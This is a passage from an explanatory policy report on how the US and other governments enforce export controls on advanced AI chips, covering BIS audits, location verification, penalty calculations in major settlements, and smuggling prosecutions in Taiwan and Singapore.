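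| Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal year 2024) | 299 (July 2026) | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 (2025) | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |
| End-use checks in a year | More than 1,400 (fiscal year 2024) | 1,840 (fiscal year 2025) | No figure |

The 2025 budget figure comes from SME Times, and the earlier figures for checks and officers abroad come from a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). BIS told Congress that the 1,840 checks took place in 73 countries and that officers posted abroad made about 88% of them. If there were still 11 such officers, each averaged nearly 150 checks that year.

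Kessler, who runs BIS, said that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier found that BIS could not show how many people it needed. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS last planned its workforce across the whole bureau in 2016. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a newer estimate, BIS did not provide the model it used. The Commerce Department agreed to draw up a long-term plan.

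The shortage also affects how BIS handles cases after it detects a possible violation. During the two years covered by the Russia audit, BIS opened 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus, of which only seven had closed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General notes that a case generally takes four to five years, close to the five-year limit for bringing a civil penalty case.

### What auditors found, and BIS's reply

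The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's second review, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers checks on goods already delivered to China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 of these checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or one for every 14,600 of the about 9.3 million U.S. exports recorded there in that period.

BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, because most American exports fall outside its authority and others, such as farm products, pose little risk. The objection is fair, but the auditors also found that BIS often failed to follow up on the shipments it had selected. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in its computer system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and staff had not closed the other 76 on time. BIS's guidance gives staff five or ten days to submit results to a supervisor, but half of the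 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese companies with poor results on the watch list.

BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open each record to see whether a check is overdue.

The Russia audit found that the specialists who selected shipments searched millions of records largely by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and most did not know or use BIS's written criteria. Follow-up was again poor. Of 94 unverified checks, 15 had not led to a watch-list entry, and one entry took 706 days.

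The China audit concluded that BIS had not done enough to enforce the controls. BIS rejected this, arguing that end-use checks are only one of its tools, but accepted both of the audit's recommendations. It accepted four of the six recommendations in the Russia audit. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage rushed visits. It also pointed out that almost 20% of the 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus had not ended favourably, which it took as proof that the checks worked.

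That percentage combines 38 checks that found signs of a violation, fewer than 6% of all checks, with 94 in which the officer could not reach a conclusion. It also does not show how many diversions BIS missed, because specialists choose shipments that already look suspicious. BIS could estimate how many it missed by also checking a small random sample of shipments.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

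Location verification would let a regulator check where an AI chip is without an in-person inspection. In the most widely discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

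Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, and the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds. The signal travelled there and back, so the server halves the time:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 6 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 600 km

Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so the reply is consistent with the declared location. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a return trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, longer than the reply took, so the chip cannot be there. Even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 900 kilometres away.

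A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A delay of 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes both cities, and the delay may be due to a busy network or an indirect cable route. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The method is weakest near borders. A 600-kilometre circle around Hanoi, for example, includes part of southern China.

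Smugglers could also disconnect a chip, which would look the same as one that is broken or in storage. If they extracted the secret key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The method also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia rented to a Chinese developer would pass.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It concludes that signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible approach, at an expected cost that is "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. BIS would probably benefit most from using the method to decide which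 data centres a small number of inspectors should visit.

### What Nvidia has offered

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips across different sites. Nvidia described it as "opt-in". On or shortly before 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

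As announced, the requirement covers businesses like Megaspeed's, but not a buyer that presents itself as an ordinary company or a reseller that never installs the servers. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that measure and report locations, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced AI chips before export. The Senate bill would allow 180 days for this, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, while a House text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would allow a year. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone tampered with it.

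The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, several sources expected Senate leaders to add it to the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, reproduced by Senator Banks's office). It was still under consideration for that bill in mid-November, and there was no sign by early December that it had become law.

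The chip industry doubts that the requirement is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on some customers partly supports Foster's account, since it shows the company considers some form of location check workable. It does not show that the tool could withstand a smuggler who controls the servers.

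### Security and privacy objections

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location features would create new weaknesses in chips that important systems depend on. Nvidia made a related argument in August 2025 against "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The company said there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Location checks differ from kill switches because the chip only has to sign a message, and nobody needs to be able to disable it. They still require software that answers outside requests, and an attacker may find a flaw in it. Data centres that keep their most sensitive machines off the internet would have to connect them or accept physical inspections.

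The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says that signal-delay checks would not enable government surveillance. A reply shows which chip sent it and roughly how far away the chip is, but not what the chip is computing. Collecting the records in one place makes them more sensitive, because together they would show how many chips each company has, where it keeps them and when it moves them. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that information. A third-party operator could keep it from Nvidia, but would become a target for hackers.

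## How penalties are calculated and reduced

Once BIS has evidence of a violation, it can send a warning letter, settle the case for a fine and other conditions, or refer it to prosecutors. It sends warnings much more often than it imposes fines. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, which produced $108 million in civil penalties, according to BIS's annual report.

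### The legal maximum

The Export Control Reform Act limits the civil fine for each violation to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and the government normally raises it each year for inflation. It was $364,992 in 2024 and rose to $374,474 on 15 January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*.

That figure still applies. The Office of Management and Budget's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that penalties did not increase for 2026 because a lapse in government funding left the office without the October 2025 inflation data. The annual adjustments cover export control penalties, among others, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

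At its current level, the fixed sum matters only for transactions worth less than $187,237, where it is more than twice the value. Coastal, a Californian manufacturer, sold brushes and related products worth $400,088 to two SMIC companies on the Entity List, which KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) counts as 18 violations. Twice the value would have been about $800,000, but the fixed sum allowed a fine of at least $6.7 million. BIS fined Coastal $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods. It then suspended the fine for a year because Coastal had shown that it could not afford to pay much, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026).

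### The base penalty

BIS rarely imposes the maximum, as Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* points out. In a settlement it starts from a base penalty, which depends on whether the company reported the violation itself and whether BIS considers the case "egregious", meaning particularly serious. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* contains the guidelines. The last two columns here apply them to a single shipment, using the current fixed sum:

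| Case | Base penalty | $1 million shipment | $20,000 shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the legal maximum | $1 million | $187,237 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the legal maximum | $2 million | $374,474 |

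Disclosure always halves the upper limit of the base penalty. A finding that a violation was egregious doubles the limit for a large shipment but multiplies it by almost nineteen for a $20,000 one. A small exporter therefore has more reason to worry about whether BIS will find its conduct egregious than about the value of the goods.

BIS's director of export enforcement decides whether a case is egregious. The decision depends mainly on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the export could harm US security or foreign policy. A case can be egregious even if the company did not intend to break the law.

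BIS then adjusts the base penalty up or down, though never above the legal maximum:

- It can increase the penalty if the company hid its conduct, ignored warnings, involved senior managers, or deliberately chose not to report a significant violation it had found.
- It can reduce the penalty if the company stopped the sales, corrected the cause, cooperated exceptionally well, or would probably have received a licence if it had applied.
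- The company's size, export experience, past violations and compliance programme can count either way.

The guidelines also take into account that a single mistake can cause many violations. When BIS settles before filing a charging letter with a judge, it generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If negotiations fail, it can add charges and seek a larger fine, so a company that contests BIS's reading of the law takes a considerable financial risk.

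### What changed in 2024

BIS revised the guidelines on 16 September 2024. Under the previous version, a company that disclosed a non-egregious violation in a $100 million transaction faced a base penalty of at most $125,000, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). BIS considered this too little to make companies invest in compliance and removed the caps. The base penalty for the same violation can now reach $50 million.

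BIS also removed fixed percentage reductions, such as up to 25% for a first violation, because companies had come to assume they were entitled to them. This gives BIS more freedom, but outsiders can no longer work out how it arrived at a fine. The base penalty is only an upper limit, and the guidelines give no figure for how much cooperation or an ignored warning changes the fine. BIS had not amended the guidelines again by late August 2026.

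### Voluntary self-disclosure

A voluntary self-disclosure is a report a company makes to BIS on its own initiative. Since 2024, BIS has had two procedures for these reports. For minor or technical violations, a company can send a short account and combine several violations from the same quarter in one report. BIS generally closes these cases within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action. If there is an aggravating factor, the company must submit a full account with supporting documents, and BIS investigates.

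The 2024 revision also lets BIS increase the penalty for a company that found a significant violation and did not disclose it. Previously, such a company only lost the reduction for disclosure. Because the increase applies only to violations the company has found, a company might see an advantage in not looking too closely. The guidelines partly counter this by treating recklessness and ignored warning signs as reasons for a larger fine.

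### Working through the GlobalFoundries fine

GlobalFoundries made 74 unlicensed shipments worth $17.1 million. The legal maximum penalty was somewhat higher than twice that value, $34.2 million, because the fixed sum of $364,992 applied to the smaller shipments. The first shipment, worth $20,000, carried that maximum instead of $40,000.

Because GlobalFoundries disclosed the violations, BIS could set a base penalty of at most half the transaction value, about $8.6 million, if it considered the case non-egregious. The company paid $500,000, which is about 6% of $8.6 million and less than 1.5% of the legal maximum.

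BIS attributed the reduction to disclosure, cooperation and corrective measures. Other parts of the guidelines also favoured GlobalFoundries, because one data-entry error caused all the violations and BIS had licensed shipments to the same recipient for another customer. BIS also chose not to charge the company over the inaccurate export data it had filed for each shipment, which could have doubled the number of violations. These factors explain why the fine was low, but they would have justified $2 million about as well as $500,000.

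### Comparing the fines

Measured against the value of the goods, BIS's fines in the main chip cases vary enormously:

| Company | Settlement | Value of goods | Fine | Fine as a share of value | Self-disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% | Yes |
| Seagate | 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | No |
| Bosch | 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | Yes |
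| Exyte | 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% | Yes |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | No |

Because the maximum is usually about twice the value, the share of the maximum is roughly half the percentage shown.

GlobalFoundries and Bosch both disclosed their violations and cooperated, and neither meant to break the law. GlobalFoundries' mistake was hidden in its customer records, whereas Bosch had much more warning. At least five outside companies had warned it, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). When compliance guidance from inside Bosch seemed relevant, a managing director told a manager to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you".

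Warnings do not explain the Exyte fine, though. Exyte's subsidiary misunderstood the law and supplied ordinary factory parts, yet its fine, relative to the value of the goods, was about eighteen times as large as GlobalFoundries'. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concludes from the case that BIS will fine companies that disclose their violations if the facts touch on a major policy concern, such as semiconductors or the Entity List. That does not explain the difference, because GlobalFoundries' case involved both. The more likely explanation is that BIS became stricter after the change of administration in January 2025, although three cases are too few to prove it.

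Lawyers describe the reduction in Bosch's fine differently. Crowell & Moring infer that BIS treated the case as non-egregious, which would cap the base penalty at half the sales value. On that reading, Bosch got no visible further reduction for its cooperation and corrective measures. In a note for the law firm Holland & Knight, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026) refer to a 50% reduction in BIS's penalty calculation. The arithmetic also fits an egregious case in which BIS halved the maximum penalty for disclosure and then halved it again for cooperation.

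Bosch paid a larger share of its sales than Seagate, which at first denied breaking the law, and disclosure cannot explain the difference. BIS settled with Seagate under the old guidelines, which may be part of the reason. But those guidelines capped fines only in non-egregious cases, and Seagate's fine averaged about $700,000 per violation, so BIS probably regarded its case as egregious. The size of the business may have mattered more. The maximum fine for Seagate was at least $2.2 billion, and BIS may have considered a fine near that disproportionate.

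The gap between the fines for Seagate and Applied Materials is even harder to justify. Both companies relied on a mistaken reading of the rules that let them keep a valuable customer. Applied Materials had received an is-informed letter about its customer, SMIC, and its machines helped SMIC make chips, which BIS could reasonably regard as more harmful than supplying disk drives. These facts support a heavier fine, but not obviously one more than seven times as large relative to the value of the goods. BIS could not have started from the maximum if Applied Materials had made a qualifying disclosure.

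Intent seems to have made little difference to the civil fines against Applied Materials and Cadence, which were nearly the same in proportion to the goods. Applied Materials (2026), like BIS's order, attributes the company's shipments to a misunderstanding, while Cadence employees deliberately hid a military customer's name. BIS fined Cadence $95.3 million, about 210% of the value of its exports to that customer, although the fine also covered some other violations. Only Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime.

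Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS penalises self-disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally. A company in GlobalFoundries' position in 2024 could expect disclosure to save it almost the entire fine. Since the Bosch and Exyte settlements, it might be fined half the value of the goods after disclosing violations that BIS might never have discovered.

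### Denial orders, audits and dismissals

A denial order bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. It also bars everyone else, including suppliers and customers, from taking part in such transactions with that company. BIS can limit an order to particular goods, destinations or customers.

BIS can temporarily deny a company's export privileges, without hearing from the company first, to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen. These orders last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them, for up to a year if the violations are repeated or continuing. BIS can also deny export privileges for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions, and it issued 29 such orders in fiscal year 2025.

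A suspended denial order has no effect as long as the company keeps to its settlement. Applied Materials is under a three-year suspended order. It depends on exporting American-made machines, so an active order would probably cost it far more than its $252.5 million fine. BIS can also use a suspended order instead of a fine when a violation is not egregious and has done no serious harm to national security. In those cases, the company has to meet conditions such as training its staff.

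According to Arnold & Porter, Applied Materials must also carry out two internal audits of its Chinese semiconductor equipment business, send BIS the findings and continue its staff training. Internal audits let BIS supervise a company without using the agency's inspectors. However, they rely on the company to examine itself, and Applied Materials' compliance staff had approved the unlawful shipments.

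BIS announced that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for those shipments no longer work for the company. Replacing the people responsible can count as a corrective measure, though dismissal is not among the sanctions in BIS's guidelines. Their departure did not bring the fine below the maximum.

### Criminal penalties

A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Courts can also order defendants to forfeit money, so the total can be much higher, as it was for Cadence.

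Actual sentences are usually far below 20 years. In fiscal year 2025, BIS's investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies, with prison sentences totaling 2,668 months. The average is less than three and a half years each, but it includes companies, which cannot go to prison. It is also a poor guide to sentences in chip cases, because BIS's list of convictions includes people who smuggled guns, drugs and aircraft parts.

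### The decision not to prosecute Bosch

The Justice Department adopted a single self-disclosure policy for corporate crime on 10 March 2026. As Rosenbaum and colleagues explain, the department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its misconduct to the right part of the department, cooperates fully and corrects the problem promptly, unless aggravating circumstances warrant prosecution. A company that reports only to BIS generally gets no credit from prosecutors, although they can make an exception if it acted in good faith.

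Bosch went to the U.S. Department of Justice's National Security Division before finishing its own investigation. It gave prosecutors documents before they asked, disciplined staff and added 66 people to its trade compliance organisation. The department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* also cites the lack of aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors also considered the BIS fine, which they judged an adequate civil remedy.

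In return, Bosch agreed to "disgorge", or give up, its pre-tax profit of $11,430,098 on the sales. This cost it nothing extra, because the agreement suspended all but about $3.6 million and BIS credited that sum towards its own fine. Bosch's total bill was therefore about $36.2 million, more than three times its profit.

The division had declined to prosecute companies before. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First Declination* (2026) lists three such decisions under earlier policies, involving MilliporeSigma in 2024 and USRA and White Deer in 2025. The department prosecuted individuals in those cases. It had not prosecuted any individuals in the Bosch case by July 2026, but its letter to the company does not protect them.

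The Bosch case is a weak test of how generous the new policy is. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that the company's violations were not wilful, and only wilful violations are crimes under the act. Prosecutors might have argued that managers deliberately avoided learning the truth, but this would have been hard to prove because the company's own compliance staff were telling those managers that the sales were lawful. A case in which employees knowingly broke the law, as Cadence's did, would be a better test of how much companies gain by disclosing violations.

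A company can also avoid prosecution without disclosing a violation. Applied Materials avoided charges even after receiving grand jury subpoenas, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials*, but it had to pay the maximum civil fine. For a company whose conduct was probably not criminal, the main financial benefit of disclosure is a lower civil penalty from BIS.

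### Did penalties rise eighteen-fold?

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in their statement on Megaspeed that the Commerce Department had brought penalties in export control cases to "new highs", with "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". The figure appears to come from BIS's annual report, which compares calendar year 2025 with 2024 alone. That comparison leaves out the rest of the Biden administration, including 2023, when BIS imposed its record fine on Seagate.

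| Calendar year | Civil penalties | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least $300 million, from Seagate alone | Not in the comparison | At least $300 million |
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

BIS's rounded figures put total penalties in 2025 at about twenty times the 2024 total. Including the Seagate fine, penalties averaged at least $158 million a year over 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 total was at most about double that average. Civil penalties in 2025 were a little over a third of the Seagate fine.

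A few large cases determine these totals. Cadence's $95.3 million made up most of the civil penalties in 2025. If BIS also counted Cadence's criminal penalties in full, the $324 million includes roughly $70 million that the company never had to pay, because of the credits between the two agencies. BIS's annual report describes the 2025 penalties as "imposed" and the 2024 penalties as "collected", which differ when an agency suspends fines. The wording may just be careless, since the same report later calls the civil penalties for both years "imposed".

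Enforcement has nevertheless increased. Indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and one large settlement cannot distort that count. In 2026, settlements with Applied Materials, Bosch, Exyte and Coastal added about $292 million in civil penalties, slightly less than Seagate's fine. A summary of research by CSIS, published by Newsroom America in October 2026, puts recent fines at three times the recent average, which is a more plausible description of the change than eighteen-fold.

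### Bills to raise the maximum

BIS wants a higher maximum penalty. Peters (2026), its head of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that current penalties are not enough to "punish and deter bad actors". He compared the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million that the government can impose for each violation of its separate arms export rules.

Keith Self, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in October 2025 that would raise the fixed statutory limit from $300,000 to $1.2 million and the alternative limit from twice to four times the transaction value. His office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025) says violators should face "real, not symbolic, consequences". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). Senator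 John Kennedy introduced a bill with the same increases on 24 June, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, as WTFVote's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026) records. By early December, there was no sign that either bill had become law.

The change would have allowed BIS to fine Applied Materials about $505 million. The maximum for GlobalFoundries would have been at least $88.8 million, but BIS fined it so far below the existing maximum that a higher one would probably have made no difference. For non-egregious cases, BIS's guidelines tie the base penalty to the value of the goods, not to the legal maximum. Unless BIS also rewrites the guidelines, the bills would mainly affect egregious cases and companies that refuse to settle.

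### Less guidance for exporters

Critics also object that BIS has raised fines while doing less to help companies understand the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government-led training and outreach have slowed. In March 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff he wanted much more enforcement against China. At the same meeting he urged officials to talk with exporters only about pending licence applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025).

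BIS's own figures are evidence against this. Its staff answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before. But that fiscal year began in October 2024, almost four months before the change of administration, and companies may have had more questions because the rules kept changing. Answering enquiries also helps only companies that know they have something to ask. Bosch's staff were confident in their mistaken advice, so a training course on the Huawei rule would have been more likely to correct them than a telephone line. Peters told Congress that BIS would use additional staff partly for more outreach to businesses.

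## Enforcement by governments outside the United States

US export law can cover a server all the way from a factory in Taiwan through a Malaysian warehouse to Shenzhen, but US investigators have no police powers along that route. BIS agents need the host government's consent to inspect the warehouse, and only local police can search it or arrest its owner. The sales records may also be abroad, and a foreign company with no American business can often ignore a US subpoena.

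Extraditing a suspect to the United States is difficult. Countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and sending a server to China without a US licence may not break local law. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States.

BIS can act alone by putting a foreign company on the Entity List or issuing a denial order. These measures cut off future supplies but cannot recover servers that have already reached China. The US government therefore needs other countries to share records, allow inspections like the one at Megaspeed in Singapore, and prosecute smugglers. Those countries can only prosecute conduct that is a crime under their own law, and Taiwan and Singapore have both based their cases on lies that smugglers allegedly told to get the servers.

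### Taiwan's controls and their gap

Taiwan's *Foreign Trade Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2019) requires exporters of "strategic high-tech goods" to get a permit and to declare the end user and intended use truthfully. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of NT$3 million (about $92,500), or both, according to Global Sanctions, a reference website.

For most goods sent to China, however, the prison sentence does not apply. Shih (2012), in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*, reports that Taiwan had put China in the same "restricted" group as Iran and North Korea, and unlicensed exports to that group were a crime. In 2012 the ministry proposed to keep China in the group only for 12 types of chipmaking equipment, such as lithography and etching machines. Exporters of other controlled goods would still need a permit, but those without one would face only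 administrative penalties, such as a small fine or a suspension from trading.

A trade official said in 2012 that Taiwan should not put its companies at a disadvantage by adopting stricter rules than other countries. The argument was reasonable then, ten years before the United States restricted AI chips, but the 12 types of equipment were still the only such goods for China in 2026. That July, a legislator contrasted them with the more than 10,000 items that Taiwan controls for other restricted places, Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reports.

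Taiwan also has its own list of restricted buyers, which had more than 10,800 entries by September 2025, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* (2025). The government added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, and Taiwanese companies now need its permission to do business with either. But smugglers can sell to a Chinese company that is not on the list. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg article, reports that Taiwan does not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Officials can warn a seller about US rules, but prosecutors have to find another offence to charge.

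### The B300 server case

Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in May 2026, on charges of falsifying documents. In late June, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in Taiwan and two other companies (王, 2026, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*). US investigators could not have carried out these searches themselves.

Keelung prosecutors announced charges on 24 August against eight people, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), though some outlets report nine. The defendants include senior managers at the Taiwanese branches of international companies. Prosecutors say false papers led Super Micro to believe that 130 servers would be installed in Taiwan, according to 大纪元's *涉走私英伟达芯片至中国 台湾8人遭起诉* (2026). The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, and the scheme allegedly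 brought in more than NT$670 million (about $21 million) in illegal gains.

The Taiwanese news service SUN MEDIA (2026) gives the alleged routes:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| To China through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| To China through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 |
| Intercepted in Taiwan | 56 |

Nvidia's rules reportedly required a site visit for any purchase of more than eight such servers. Prosecutors accuse one of its managers of approving the shipments anyway. Nvidia and Super Micro say they are working with the authorities.

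The main charges are breach of trust and forgery, and some defendants also face securities charges, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026). Prosecutors therefore have to show that the defendants falsified documents or betrayed a company's interests. The destination helps explain the motive, but sending the servers to China is not itself the crime. A dealer could buy a used server and send it to Shenzhen without committing either offence, provided the dealer deceived no one and completed the customs form correctly.

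In October, New Taipei prosecutors brought charges against ten more people. They allegedly bought restricted military-grade chips made by two American companies and sold them on to Hong Kong, from where the chips were to go to China (Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026)).

### Taiwan's plan to make the exports a crime

On 16 October 2026, Taiwan's Liberty Times (2026) reported that the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had confirmed a plan to put AI servers and advanced chips on the control list. Sending them to China without permission would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*, Kung linked the plan to commitments in a trade agreement that cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%.

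Kung gave no start date. Taiwan's Public Television Service (2026) reports that the legislature held a public hearing on 2 November and that the ministry was still working on the details. Two days later, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry intended to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule. In June, an unnamed source had told Bloomberg that Taiwan would probably set a threshold for processing power, as the United States does, but had not decided how closely to follow American policy.

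The ministry could close most of the gap without a new law, because the act lets it decide which goods to control and for which destinations. A law professor at the hearing favoured this approach, and others said it would be more flexible. The act also requires permission to ship specified goods through Taiwanese ports to restricted places, and lets customs officers detain them. If the ministry applied these rules to AI chips bound for China, officers could stop foreign-owned servers in transit as well as Taiwanese exports.

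Some legislators want to amend the act instead. Their bill would allow up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, and would cover goods sent to China through a third country, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing Taiwan's *United Daily News*. The bill would also require courts to confiscate illegal gains. Confiscation might matter more than the fine, since even NT$10 million is less than 2% of the gains alleged in the B300 case.

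The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reports that the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group, held three press conferences in the first half of 2026 to complain that officials had left the gap open. Kung had warned in July that wider controls would affect the industry's interests and that several ministries needed to study them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and assembles many of the servers, so errors in the new rules could delay much lawful trade.

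### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that Dell and Super Micro had supplied to companies there. Two Singaporeans allegedly conspired in 2024 to deceive a supplier by promising that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. The third man, a Chinese citizen, allegedly told a supplier in 2023 that a Singapore company called Luxuriate Your Life would use the equipment. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million.

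The charge was fraud by false representation, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Singapore has an export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, but the government says it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. It enforces controls agreed by groups of countries, and the US restrictions on AI chips go further than those. A fraud charge avoids the question of whether the servers needed a permit. It also lets Singapore act against smuggling without appearing to enforce American policy against China, although ministers have not given this as a reason.

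A fraud case requires less evidence about the goods and more about what the defendants told the supplier. Prosecutors must prove that the statements were false and that the defendants made them dishonestly, and may still need foreign records to do so. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that Singapore did not know whether that was their final destination. If they stayed with an undeclared user in Malaysia, the statements to the supplier could still have been false even though nothing reached China.

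The court adjourned the case several times in the following months while the investigation continued. In June 2025 it set the next hearing for 22 August.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, would immediately need a permit. Unlike Singapore's fraud charge, the rule applies to the shipment itself, so a smuggler could break it without deceiving a supplier.

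The ministry had not yet added these chips to its list of strategic goods. It relied instead on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers unlisted goods. An exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods will be misused. The announcement referred to all exports of the chips, but a defendant could argue that the section applies only if the exporter had reason to suspect misuse. Adding the chips to the list would remove that argument.

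The phrase "US origin" could cause another dispute. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, so US law may cover them through the foreign direct product rule rather than as US-origin goods. The Malaysian ministry presumably meant to include American-designed chips, but a criminal court might read the phrase more narrowly.

Malaysia does not appear to have announced a prosecution under the rule. Officials could still learn from permit applications who is moving chips, but the ministry has not published figures on the applications.

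### Chinese law against compliance

While Taiwan and Malaysia are moving closer to US rules, China can penalise companies for following them. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out or helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese people or companies. A Chinese customer that loses its supply can sue for damages in a Chinese court. Regulations issued in March 2025 also let officials summon a company and order it to change its conduct.

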